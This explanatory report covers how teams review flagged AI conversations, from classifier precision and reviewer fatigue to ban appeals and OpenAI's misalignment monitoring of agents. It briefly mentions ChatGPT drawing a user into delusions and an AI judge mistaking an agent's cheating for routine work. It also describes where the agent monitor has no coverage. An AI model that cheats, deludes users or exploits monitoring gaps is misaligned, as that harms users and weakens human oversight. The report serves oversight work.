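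An image classifier with 85% recall (r) and a 0.5% false-positive rate (f) has an r / f of 170. On a test set that is half abusive and half harmless images, it produces 170 true flags for every false one, a precision of 99.4%. On a service where 1 image in 10,000 is abusive, the same classifier produces about 59 false flags for every true one, and precision falls to 1.7%.

These rates are invented, but real tools have the same problem. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document on a model's training, tests and limitations, for a new classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in images. Unlike hash-matching, the classifier can detect images that nobody has identified before. ROOST makes free moderation software and has connected it to the classifier. Its *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls the card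 the first ever for a CSAM classifier and notes that the card explains why precision can be very different on real traffic than on a held-out test set. Organisations need that information to set thresholds and plan how many reviewers to have.

OpenAI also compared the classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images and find roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, the classifier would flag 520 to find about the same 100, and precision would rise from 10% to about 19%. That fits OpenAI's statement that images the classifier flagged were about twice as likely to contain abuse.

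The comparison is more useful for planning than a score from a balanced test set, because both tools ran on the same traffic. Reviewers would open about half as many images to find the same number of abusive ones. But the ratio doesn't give the precision itself, which could have doubled from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%, with very different effects on staffing. The comparison also can't reveal abusive images that both tools miss.

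Early partners' results depend heavily on the service and on what it counts. At fal, which hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new CSAM, so they opened about 1.4 flagged items for each confirmed one. Precision would probably fall if fal lowered the threshold, because the 72% covers only the top of the score range. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one flagged case in four led to a ban. Reviewers may confirm a problem without banning anyone, so the ban rate doesn't measure precision. A third partner, SafetyKit, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. That figure is recall, which doesn't measure how many harmless drawings reviewers would have to look at.

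The card also reports recall by the estimated race of the people in the images. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. The share it missed was therefore about 2.5 to 4 times as high for images tagged as Black as for the other groups. If the test set resembles real cases, a single threshold gives some children much less protection than others.

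A review team wouldn't notice this from precision, because reviewers could confirm nearly every flag they opened without ever seeing the missed images. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI with making the gap visible. Other developers don't publish model cards, so nobody can tell whether their classifiers do better. ROOST adds that performance is weaker on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not yet tested the classifier on video. Images of very young children may score too low even though the potential harm is high, so a queue ranked by score alone could place them too far down.

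Other documentation is much less useful for planning. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) covers a free tool that flags harmful text and images. It gives each category a score called AUPRC, which summarises precision across all levels of recall on a test set. The scores range from 0.950 for sexual content to 0.637 for threatening harassment, with 0.826 for statements of self-harm intent. A higher score means better detection on that test, but it doesn't tell a developer what share of flags will be correct at a particular threshold. OpenAI ran these tests on public data available when it released the model in September 2024, and a developer's own users may write very differently. Reading a few hundred flags from the developer's own service would give a better estimate.

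### Merging duplicates and adding up weak flags

A queue can contain the same problem many times. OpenAI warns alongside its child safety figures for the first half of 2025 that it may send the authorities several reports about the same user or piece of content. Similarly, someone who submits 40 slight variations of a forbidden prompt can produce 40 flags. Software can merge them into one item that shows the number of attempts and the most serious reply.

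In the running example, merging repeats would bring the 2,810 flags within the review capacity of 2,500 if 11% of them were repeats. But the software should merge only the review of the repeated content. If ten accounts upload the same image, one reviewer can judge the image once, but someone still has to look at each account, because one may belong to an abuser and another to a person reporting the abuse.

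Combining flags by account can also reveal problems that no single transcript shows. Suppose 1 in 10,000 accounts belongs to a fraudster, and a weak detector flags 5% of fraudsters' conversations and 1% of everyone else's. Each flag multiplies the odds that the account belongs to a fraudster by 5. Each unflagged conversation multiplies them by 0.95 / 0.99, or about 0.96. So

odds after = odds before × 5^(flagged conversations) × 0.96^(unflagged conversations)

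If an account has 20 conversations, the chance of fraud is about 0.02% when one is flagged, 0.6% when three are, and 14% when five are. An account with five flags is clearly worth reviewing, even if none of the flagged conversations would be worth reading on its own.

Counting flags alone would be unfair to heavy users. Someone with 500 harmless conversations gets five false flags on average at a 1% false-positive rate. The formula allows for this, because the 495 unflagged conversations reduce the chance of fraud to practically zero. A fraudster could exploit this by filling an account with harmless chat, so it's safer to look at short periods as well as the whole history.

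The formula also assumes that each flag is separate evidence. A novelist who discusses the same murder plot in five conversations may set off the same false alarm five times. The software should count those flags as little more than one, because counting each in full would make the false alarm look more certain with every repeat.

Adding up flags requires knowing which conversations came from the same person. This is harder when a developer builds an app on an AI company's model, because thousands of people may use the app through one business account. In its guide, OpenAI asks developers to send a stable identifier for each user, and to scramble email addresses or usernames first to avoid revealing who the person is. OpenAI can then trace a pattern to one user, with less risk of disrupting the whole app.

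### Separate queues by severity

The order of a single ranked list depends heavily on the harm weights. In the earlier table, a possible threat to life outranked spam at any probability above 0.8%. If a poor detector produced 3,000 such flags a day, a team that can review 2,500 a day might read nothing else. If the weight were much lower, a real threat could sit behind thousands of routine cases.

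Separate queues make the review order depend less on these guesses. Suppose a fraud campaign produces 5,000 extra flags in one morning. If reviewers read a single queue in order of arrival, a suicide threat that came in just afterwards would wait two days. In a separate urgent queue, it would wait only behind other urgent cases. The urgent queue can also have a lower threshold, reviewers trained for these cases, and staff at night and on weekends, which would be wasteful for spam.

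The urgent queue needs spare capacity, because emergencies have to wait if its reviewers are always busy. Those reviewers can read routine cases when the urgent queue is empty. The routine queues also need some guaranteed review time, or a steady stream of urgent false alarms could stop all work on cases such as fraud. Software assigns each case to a queue before anyone has read the transcript, so a reviewer who finds a threat to life in a spam case must be able to move it to the urgent queue immediately.

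### Time for random and novel cases

The reading rule counts only the harm averted in the case at hand, not what the team learns from reading. A team that follows the rule strictly will never read the transcripts its detectors score near zero. If a new kind of fraud scores low, nobody reads or labels any examples, so the next version of the detector scores it low again.

One remedy is to reserve a fixed share of reading time for transcripts chosen without using the ranking. If reviewers can read 2,500 transcripts a day, a 10% share is 250. They might read 100 random transcripts that the second judge discarded, 50 random conversations that the classifier never flagged, and 100 novel cases, such as problems that an open-ended judge put under "other" or reports that matched no existing cluster.

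Over 30 days, the first group comes to 3,000 discards. In the running example, about 1 in 1,090 of these is real, so reviewers would expect to find two or three missed cases. If they found twenty, they would know the judge was losing far more than 10% of the true flags. The 1,500 unflagged conversations would probably contain no real cases of the original problem, but reviewers could still find something common in them that nobody had thought to look for.

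Random reading would leave the team only 2,250 reviews a day for the ranked queue, and the daily shortfall would grow from 310 to 560 unless the team raised a threshold or hired more people. If the ranking works, the additional conversations that go unreviewed will be the ones least worth reviewing. The team needs the random reading to tell whether the ranking still works, but under pressure it will be tempted to drop that reading first because it rarely finds anything.

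## What repeated false alarms do to reviewers, and what helps

The staffing figures so far assume that reviewers recognise every real case they open. Reviewers sometimes miss one, and a queue full of false alarms can make them miss more. They may stop expecting real cases, lose concentration over a long shift, or stop taking a noisy detector seriously. They may also make the opposite error and start to count milder and milder conversations as problems.

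Most research on these effects comes from X-ray screening, medicine and computer security. Journalists and former employees are the main sources of information about people who read AI conversations for a living.

### OpenAI's review team

In 2025, OpenAI said that a "small team" reviews conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, a republished investigation, describes a tiny group that has to search millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing content. A woman the report calls Sarah used to feel that her job was like reading people's diaries.

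Some conversations are also far too long to review in the usual way. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses the chats in which ChatGPT drew Allan Brooks into delusions, which run to more than a million words. At 250 words a minute, one person reading six hours a day would need 11 working days to finish them. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in these chats, so a reviewer could have started with the flagged messages. Adler told Fortune that the human safety nets seem not to have worked in this case.

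A larger team could shorten the delays, but it would still overlook some of the cases it opened.

### Missing what is rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained a tool, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

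The effect also occurs among professionals. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes how researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the later session, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

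Breast screening finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women. In the running example, about nine of every 1,000 conversations the classifier flags are real cases, so a reviewer who reads 72 of them a day would see a real case roughly every day and a half.

Reviewers can miss more cases without getting worse at telling real ones from harmless ones. Let H be the share of real cases that a reviewer confirms, and F the share of harmless ones that the reviewer wrongly confirms. Signal detection theory separates skill (d′) from caution (c):

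d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A reviewer who confirms 93% of real cases and 3% of harmless ones has a d′ of 3.4 and a c of 0.2. A second reviewer who confirms 70% of real cases and 0.2% of harmless ones is just as skilled, with the same d′ of 3.4, but demands stronger evidence, with a c of 1.2.

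Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) review the field in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* and describe this shift towards caution as a consistent finding. They also describe a second threshold, for how long someone searches before giving up. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each bag when threats are rare. This could be a bigger problem with text, because a picture is all visible at once, but someone who stops reading a long agent session after ten pages can't see what happened on page 40.

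The rarity of each kind of target matters too. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of trials from a baggage-search game. Of the 78 illegal items players had to look for, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found only 27% of those, compared with 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer who sees fraud every hour could therefore still miss something much rarer, such as a poisoning plot.

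*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* did not find the effect, even among novices, possibly because its task was fairly easy. Some misses may also happen because people who have pressed "nothing there" hundreds of times start pressing it too quickly. Many catch the mistake if they can correct their last answer. A review tool with a one-key "dismiss" button could cause the same mistakes, and an undo button would be a simple precaution.

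### Tiring over a long watch

Norman Mackworth's experiments, published in 1948, grew out of concern about wartime radar operators. Participants watched a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and had to report each double step, which occurred 12 times every half-hour. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and 26% to 28% in each half-hour after that, so most of the decline happened within an hour.

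Researchers still dispute the cause. Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in a 2016 review that much of the apparent loss of skill in such tasks may be a statistical artefact. False alarms are often so close to zero that they can hardly fall. If people simply become more cautious, hits fall while false alarms barely move, and d′ appears to drop.

Mackworth's participants had to catch a signal that vanished immediately. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that medical images stay on the screen until the reader moves on. Transcripts do too, so a reviewer whose mind wanders can go back a page. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (2020), Buser and colleagues had professional airport screeners review simulated X-ray images for an hour and found no clear decline in detection. A tired transcript reviewer may be more likely to skim than to miss a signal. A team can check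 for this by comparing reading times and confirmation rates in the first and last hours of a shift.

### Ignoring alarms that are usually wrong

People also learn how far to trust an alarm. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker et al., 2017) examined three and a half years of electronic records from 112 primary care clinicians. The software warned them about drugs and reminded them of recommended care, such as overdue tests. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder during a patient's visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient.

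Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians responded less to alerts when more of them arrived together and when more of them were repeats. The number of patients a clinician saw had no effect. Clinicians also didn't become less responsive to newly introduced reminders as the months passed, which is evidence against the popular idea that people simply become desensitized to an alarm over time. The effect of repeated alerts is another reason to merge duplicate flags in transcript review.

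However, the study measured whether clinicians accepted alerts, not whether they were right to reject them, and dismissing a useless alert is good judgment. Clinicians are also trying to treat a patient when an alert appears, whereas a transcript reviewer's whole job is to check flags. Reviewers may therefore be less likely to ignore a flag and more likely to open it after already deciding it is false.

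Computer security analysts are a closer comparison, because they check alarms for a living. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres and interviewed 21. Participants confirmed that most alarms were false but said many had a "benign trigger", meaning the software had correctly detected something that turned out to be legitimate, such as an administrator running an unusual script.

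Transcript reviewers see many alerts that are correct but harmless, including hacking exercises and the web addresses in Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts. If the review form offers only "real" and "false alarm", developers can't tell a broken detector from one that works but looks for something too broad. A third option, such as "correct but harmless", would separate them. The study collected opinions and didn't measure how many real attacks the analysts missed.

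### Widening the category

Reviewers can also err in the other direction, by flagging too much. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. When the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 6% for some participants, they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when the researchers warned participants about the effect or paid them to resist it.

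Another of their experiments was much more like transcript review. Participants read short research proposals and decided whether each was ethical. As unethical proposals became rare, participants began to reject harmless ones. People who review conversations for harm might also start flagging harmless ones as safeguards improve and the worst cases disappear from the queue.

This could hide real progress. In the running example, the AI judge leaves 810 real cases and about 2,000 false flags in the queue each day. If a better model cut the real cases to 710 but reviewers started to confirm an extra 5% of the false flags, the number of confirmed cases would stay almost the same, and managers could conclude that the new model had made no difference.

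Later studies found that the effect depends heavily on feedback. According to Caruso and colleagues, people who sort items without learning whether they were right tend to widen the category, while those who do learn tend to become too cautious. In a test with photographs of skin lesions, the widening was weak. In two more realistic tasks, spotting road hazards and identifying blood cells, withholding feedback mostly removed the excess caution but did not reliably widen the category.

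So the likely error depends on the type of judgment. Reviewers risk widening a category when it shades gradually into harmless behaviour, as emotional dependence does, and nobody tells them where the line is. They are more likely to miss cases when the evidence is a small detail in a long text, such as an agent's use of somebody else's password. One reviewer could make both errors on the same day, overlooking the password and counting a mildly clingy chat as emotional dependence, and the total number of confirmed cases might still look normal.

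### Relying on the machine's verdict

Seeing an AI judge's score can make reviewers think less for themselves. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

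Experience helped, but even the best group followed many bad suggestions. The problem may be worse when reviewing text, because an AI judge can give a fluent explanation along with its score. A hurried reviewer could accept an explanation like the one Opus 4.6 gave when it mistook cheating for routine work. Over-reliance can also raise a detector's measured precision without improving the detector, because reviewers confirm whatever the judge rates highly.

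### The distress of reading

Disturbing text can harm the people who read it. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reports on the outsourcing company Sama, whose staff labelled text about violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter. According to Popular Science's *Building ChatGPT’s AI content filters devastated workers’ mental health*, the workers said they read 150 to 250 passages a day, while Sama said it expected about 70. Counselling was available, but the workers said it wasn't enough.

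In the Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI*, the reporter says all the workers described the job as traumatic. The reporter was used to interviewing Facebook moderators, who look at images and videos, and took a while to understand how badly text alone could affect people.

These workers were labelling training data, not looking for users in danger. Low pay and long hours may have added to the harm. A reviewer of live conversations has the further burden of knowing that the person in the transcript is real and may still be at risk. The diary comparison in the report on OpenAI's team suggests how personal the material can be.

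Jobs can also become more disturbing over time. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces a report about a woman named Sawyer who had expected to write content but ended up rating the output of Google's Gemini. At first she dealt with violent or sexually explicit material only occasionally, but it later became her entire job. Better filtering could have a similar effect on a transcript review team, because removing the harmless conversations leaves reviewers with the worse ones.

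### Better filtering before people read

Filtering is still the most promising remedy, because it makes real cases more common in the queue. The table combines the earlier review arrangements with the miss rates from the 2005 baggage experiment. Values between the experiment's three test points are estimates.

| Arrangement | Real cases in queue | Share of queue that is real | Assumed share missed by reviewers | Real cases found |
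|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 900 | 0.9% | 30% | 630 |
| Classifier, then judge | 810 | 29% | 12% | 713 |
| The same, with shared errors | 810 | 11% | 16% | 680 |
| Lower classifier threshold, then judge | 882 | 18% | 14% | 759 |

On these assumptions, the judge filters out 90 real cases before anyone reads them, but reviewers still find 83 more than they would without it. Lowering the classifier's threshold makes real cases rarer in the queue again, but it adds enough of them to give the best result. The earlier calculation assumed perfect reviewers, so the judge seemed to reduce recall and help only by saving staff time.

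Nobody knows whether people who read transcripts miss cases at these rates. The direction of the effect is plausible, since the mammogram study found a similar gap among experts, but a team should measure its own miss rate before relying on the table. A filter also does little for the rarest kinds of problem. If 29% of the queue is real cases but nearly all of them are fraud, reviewers will still very rarely see a plan to poison someone. A separate queue for threats to life helps because its reviewers have fewer things to look for.

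### Planting known cases

People miss targets more often when the targets are rare, and many attempts to fix this have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Making people wait before they answered didn't eliminate the effect, and neither did showing them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at. Recording them on video improved detection overall, but the effect was just as large. Similar measures in transcript review, such as a minimum reading time, may therefore be less useful than they sound.

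Planting known cases has worked better. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. The students did one block of 250 displays without help. In another block, the researchers added 50 displays with feedback. For half the students, the added displays were scattered through the block and all contained a T. For the rest, the added displays came together in the middle of the block and half of them contained a T.

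Both versions improved detection in the real displays. The effect was large (partial eta squared of 0.25, meaning the intervention accounted for about a quarter of the variation left after allowing for other factors). False alarms stayed below 2.2%. The students also spent about 8% longer on displays without a T (2.99 seconds instead of 2.76).

In further experiments, students looked for both a T and an O. Planting mostly Ts helped them find Ts much more than it helped them find Os. The benefit seemed to come from making the target feel more common, not from the feedback alone. A team that plants only fraud cases may therefore do little to help reviewers notice an agent that misuses a password. The team needs to plant examples of every kind of serious case, but it can't do this for kinds of problems that nobody has thought of.

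In airport security, Threat Image Projection inserts a fictitious gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag and tells screeners immediately when they find it. Managers use the results to decide who needs more training. In medicine, however, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in an earlier set of experiments, bursts of common targets with feedback helped people find rare ones but also increased false alarms.

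The extra work depends on how many cases the team plants. Becker and colleagues planted one for every five real displays. At that rate, a queue of 2,810 transcripts a day would grow by 562 and need 47 reviewers instead of 39. The gain would probably be small, because 29% of the flags in that queue are already correct. Planting makes more sense in the urgent queue, where perhaps 2% of flags are correct and a missed case does the most harm.

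Far fewer planted cases are enough to measure performance, although not to compare individual reviewers closely. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted cases in a month, their true detection rate could be from about 66% to 90%. Pooling ten such reviewers gives 500 cases and narrows the range to roughly 76% to 83%.

Teams can also use planted cases to check whether reviewers have started confirming milder conversations, as long as some of the cases are harmless but borderline. If reviewers confirmed 10% of these borderline cases in January and 25% of similar ones in June, their standard has changed. The software must remove planted cases before escalation, or someone could report an invented person to the police.

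### Feedback that covers misses

Rapid feedback can make the low-prevalence effect worse. When nearly every message is "correct, nothing there", people learn that real cases are rare and become more reluctant to report one. Caruso and colleagues describe two similar sets of experiments in which people missed more rare targets when they got feedback after every answer.

What the feedback emphasises also matters. In one mammography experiment, summaries that exaggerated how many cancers people had missed made them too quick to report cancer, which is the opposite of the usual error.

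Transcript reviewers often get feedback on only one kind of mistake. A user who loses an account unfairly may appeal, but a fraudster whose case a reviewer dismissed won't report the mistake. If appeals are the main source of feedback, reviewers will mostly learn about cases where they were too harsh. A team can balance this without misleading anyone by also showing reviewers real cases that they or their colleagues missed, drawn from planted cases and random audits.

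Money can also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a higher reward than common ones, although rarity still affected performance more than reward did. In transcript review, however, a bonus for each confirmed threat would be risky because it would also reward reviewers for exaggerating mild ones.

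### A second reader

If two reviewers each miss 12% of real cases and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1.4%. But some cases are hard for everyone, so reviewers' mistakes are not fully independent. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, participants saw the same displays twice and missed the same type of target both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% predicted by chance. With the same ratio, two reviewers would both miss about 2.7% of real cases, still far fewer than the 12% one reviewer would miss.

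Experiments are less encouraging than this arithmetic. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second reader reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it didn't.

Having two people read every transcript would raise the number of reviewers from 39 to 78. Giving a second reviewer only the transcripts that the first dismissed, about 2,100 a day, would be cheaper because it would take 29 more reviewers instead of 39. If the second reviewers did as well as the calculation predicts, they would find about 75 more real cases at roughly $140 each. That is seven times the average cost of finding a case on the first reading, but easily worth paying to find threats to life.

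However, fewer than 5% of the dismissed transcripts would be real cases, compared with 29% of the original queue, so the second readers would be more likely to miss the real ones. Software should mix the dismissed transcripts into the ordinary queue and hide the first verdict. The team also needs a rule for disagreements. A third person could settle them but might have many cases to decide, since even the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI often disagreed.

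### Hiding the score at first

To reduce over-reliance, a team can ask reviewers for a provisional verdict before showing them the AI judge's. Fogliato and colleagues tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who had to commit first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, and the extra step didn't make them slower. But they rejected good advice as well as bad, and were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

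Hiding the score is therefore most useful when the judge is often wrong or when the team wants an unbiased measure of the judge's precision. Reviewers still know that software flagged the transcript, which is a hint. Mixing in some random transcripts weakens that hint.

If reviewers of long transcripts saw nothing the judge wrote, not even a summary, they would have to read far more private and disturbing text and might never reach the important page. A reasonable compromise is to show them the passages the judge relied on, plus a few chosen at random, but hide its score and explanation until they have answered.

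### Breaks and rotation

There is good evidence that breaks help in the kind of task Mackworth studied. When his participants alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their performance didn't show the usual decline. That schedule would halve each person's reading time, and the hour-long X-ray experiment suggests that such frequent rests may be unnecessary when the material stays on the screen. A ten-minute break every hour would take up only a sixth of the shift, so a team of 39 would have to grow to about 47 to read the same number of transcripts.

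The distress that reviewers describe is a stronger reason for rotation than any measured gain in accuracy. A team could limit how many hours a week anyone spends on suicide, abuse or violence, and fill the rest with coding agents or spam. Reviewers would then build expertise more slowly, because somebody who reads about suicide one day a week takes five times as long to get the same experience. Moving between queues also changes how common reviewers expect real cases to be. A reviewer who comes from a spam queue where 90% of flags are real may expect too many real cases in the urgent queue, and one who comes from random audits may expect none. A few planted cases with feedback at the start of each session could reset those expectations.

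## Deciding what to do about a confirmed case

A reviewer who confirms a real problem still has to decide who should act on it. The response can be a software change that the user never notices, or a call that sends police to the user's home. One case may need several responses. In the operations covered by Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company stopped the activity, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate.

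### The possible actions

The table lists the main actions, roughly in order of how much a mistake can hurt the person affected. Telling a regulator comes last because it mostly affects the company.

| Action | Evidence it needs | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the detector | A labelled sample in which the same error recurs | Nothing at first, but a careless fix can hide real cases later |
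| Change the model | A failure that staff can reproduce, plus tests on harmless requests | Worse answers or needless refusals for many people |
| Warn the user | A breach of the rules, read in context | Embarrassment, and reluctance to ask legitimate questions |
| Ban the account | A serious or repeated breach, and confidence about who was using the account | Lost work, saved conversations and paid service |
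| Tell the business customer or a parent | Evidence that the case involves that customer's app or that parent's child | An employer or relative learns something private, or suspects something false |
| Tell the police | A credible risk that someone will come to serious harm | A police visit, an arrest or weeks in custody |
| Tell a regulator | Facts that fit a legal definition | Little for the user, but wasted effort for the company and the regulator |

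A ban depends on what the user has already written, but the same evidence can be far too weak for a police report, which depends on what the user may do next. For example, a novelist who keeps demanding forbidden material may deserve a ban but be no danger to anyone.

The mildest actions, such as changing the model, affect the most people. If a change made the model wrongly refuse 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations, the service in the running example would turn away about 10,000 a day. A mistaken ban affects one account, though that account can belong to a whole company. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an unverified post, a business with agricultural customers says it lost its Claude accounts overnight. Its separate developer account kept working and was billed for renewal, but the administrators could no longer log in to see what they were paying for. A day and a half later, they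 had heard nothing about their appeal.

A user in danger needs a different kind of help. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because ChatGPT conversations are unusually private. When OpenAI notifies a parent about a teenager, it shares only the information needed to keep the teenager safe, and the parent can't read the conversation. In April 2026, OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact who could receive a similar notice.

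### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic publishes counts of bans, appeals and reversals every six months. The table combines the reports from February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals per 100 appeals | Reversals per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
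| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 | 3.7 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and Anthropic's report doesn't explain why. The grounds for a ban added in the two 2026 reports can't explain the jump, because they already applied to the earlier count of 1.45 million. They include breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on which countries Anthropic serves.

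The counts also can't serve as a base rate for dangerous conversations. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports complaints from users that Anthropic blocked them after they proved their identity with Russian documents. If the documents were the reason, those bans were unrelated to what the users typed.

It is tempting to read the last column as an error rate of 0.37%. That would be right only if every wrongly banned user appealed and every such appeal succeeded. Otherwise,

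wrong bans = reversals / (share of wrongly banned users who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed)

If 30% of wrongly banned users appeal and half of them win, the 42,000 reversals would mean 280,000 wrong bans. That is 2.5% of all bans, almost seven times the apparent rate. Many people will open a new account or move to a competitor instead of appealing. Those who do appeal may get a reviewer who repeats the first reviewer's mistake, especially if the new reviewer can see the first verdict.

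Applying the success rate of appeals to every ban would give 1.2 million wrong bans. That is probably too high, because people who appeal are probably innocent more often than those who don't. Someone who runs a thousand fake accounts, for example, has little reason to appeal each ban. The rise from 3.3 to 10.6 reversals per 100 appeals is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake or become better at admitting mistakes.

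The company could estimate its error rate by having fresh reviewers re-examine a random sample of bans without seeing the original verdicts. If they found 25 mistakes in 1,000 bans, the error rate would probably be between 1.7% and 3.7%. The company could also separate bans for violence from bans for spam or location, since a mistake in one group is much more serious than in another. Neither the sample nor the appeals would reveal dangerous accounts that the company failed to ban.

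### Alerts to developers

When a business builds its own agent on an AI company's model, the business may be the only one that knows what the agent was supposed to do. OpenAI therefore sends some developers alerts about their agents' behaviour. OpenAI's technical documentation page *Misalignment monitoring* describes a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and actions and checks whether it is interpreting its instructions properly in high-stakes situations, such as when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes.

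The first message to the developer's server contains only an identification number for the alert. The developer's software has to confirm that the message came from OpenAI and then use the number to retrieve the details. These include a category of concern, the identifiers of the request and response, and whether OpenAI registered a block on the conversation. They may also include a short reason, which only describes the category and contains no transcript or full investigation. The reason can be blank for customers who have arranged for OpenAI to store nothing.

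An alert doesn't prove that the user broke a rule or that the agent disobeyed, because the monitor can flag legitimate work. It can also miss real problems. The field about the block is easy to misread, because it confirms only that OpenAI registered the block. The agent may have carried on, and the block doesn't undo what it had already done. The monitor works in the background while the agent acts, so an alert about deleted files may arrive after the files are gone.

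The developer's staff need to find the affected task in their own records, compare what the agent did with what the user wanted, and check the current state of any files, accounts or payments involved. If OpenAI has stopped the conversation, the developer's software should send it no further actions and shouldn't automatically retry the task. Staff also need to preserve their records, which may be the only detailed account of what happened if OpenAI doesn't store the customer's data.

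Coverage depends on technical choices that a developer may have made for other reasons. OpenAI can stop a conversation automatically only if the developer uses its newer interface, the Responses API, in a way that lets OpenAI recognise a continuing conversation. Other requests through that interface can trigger alerts but not automatic stops. The older interface, Chat Completions, supports neither. A lack of alerts therefore doesn't show that an agent is behaving well, because the agent may not be monitored.

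When a developer's customers misuse a model, the response also involves the developer. According to *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), OpenAI tells developers when their users try to upload or create child sexual abuse material and gives them a chance to ban the person. If the pattern persists, OpenAI bans the developer. Because the developer may be complicit and could warn the user after an alert, OpenAI also reports the user to the authorities itself.

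### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The best-known dispute about a confirmed case began in June 2025, when OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar. These systems scan for people who use the company's models to further violence. OpenAI's vice president of global policy later told the Canadian government in a letter that the account then went to human reviewers (O'Leary, 2026). They had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police.

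About a dozen OpenAI employees debated what to do, according to The Standard, which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm critical of the company, says some of them wanted to contact Canadian police but OpenAI's leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company.

OpenAI's rule at the time was to refer a user only if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The company says it found no credible or imminent planning in the account. Such a rule works well for a user who names a school and a date but badly for someone who repeatedly returns to violent ideas without a timetable, because a reviewer can believe the danger is real and still have to conclude that it isn't imminent.

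In February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people and injured 27 others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then died from a self-inflicted gunshot wound. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after learning of the attack (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect*, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). After Van Rootselaar's name became public, the company discovered a second ChatGPT account that its system for detecting returning banned users had missed.

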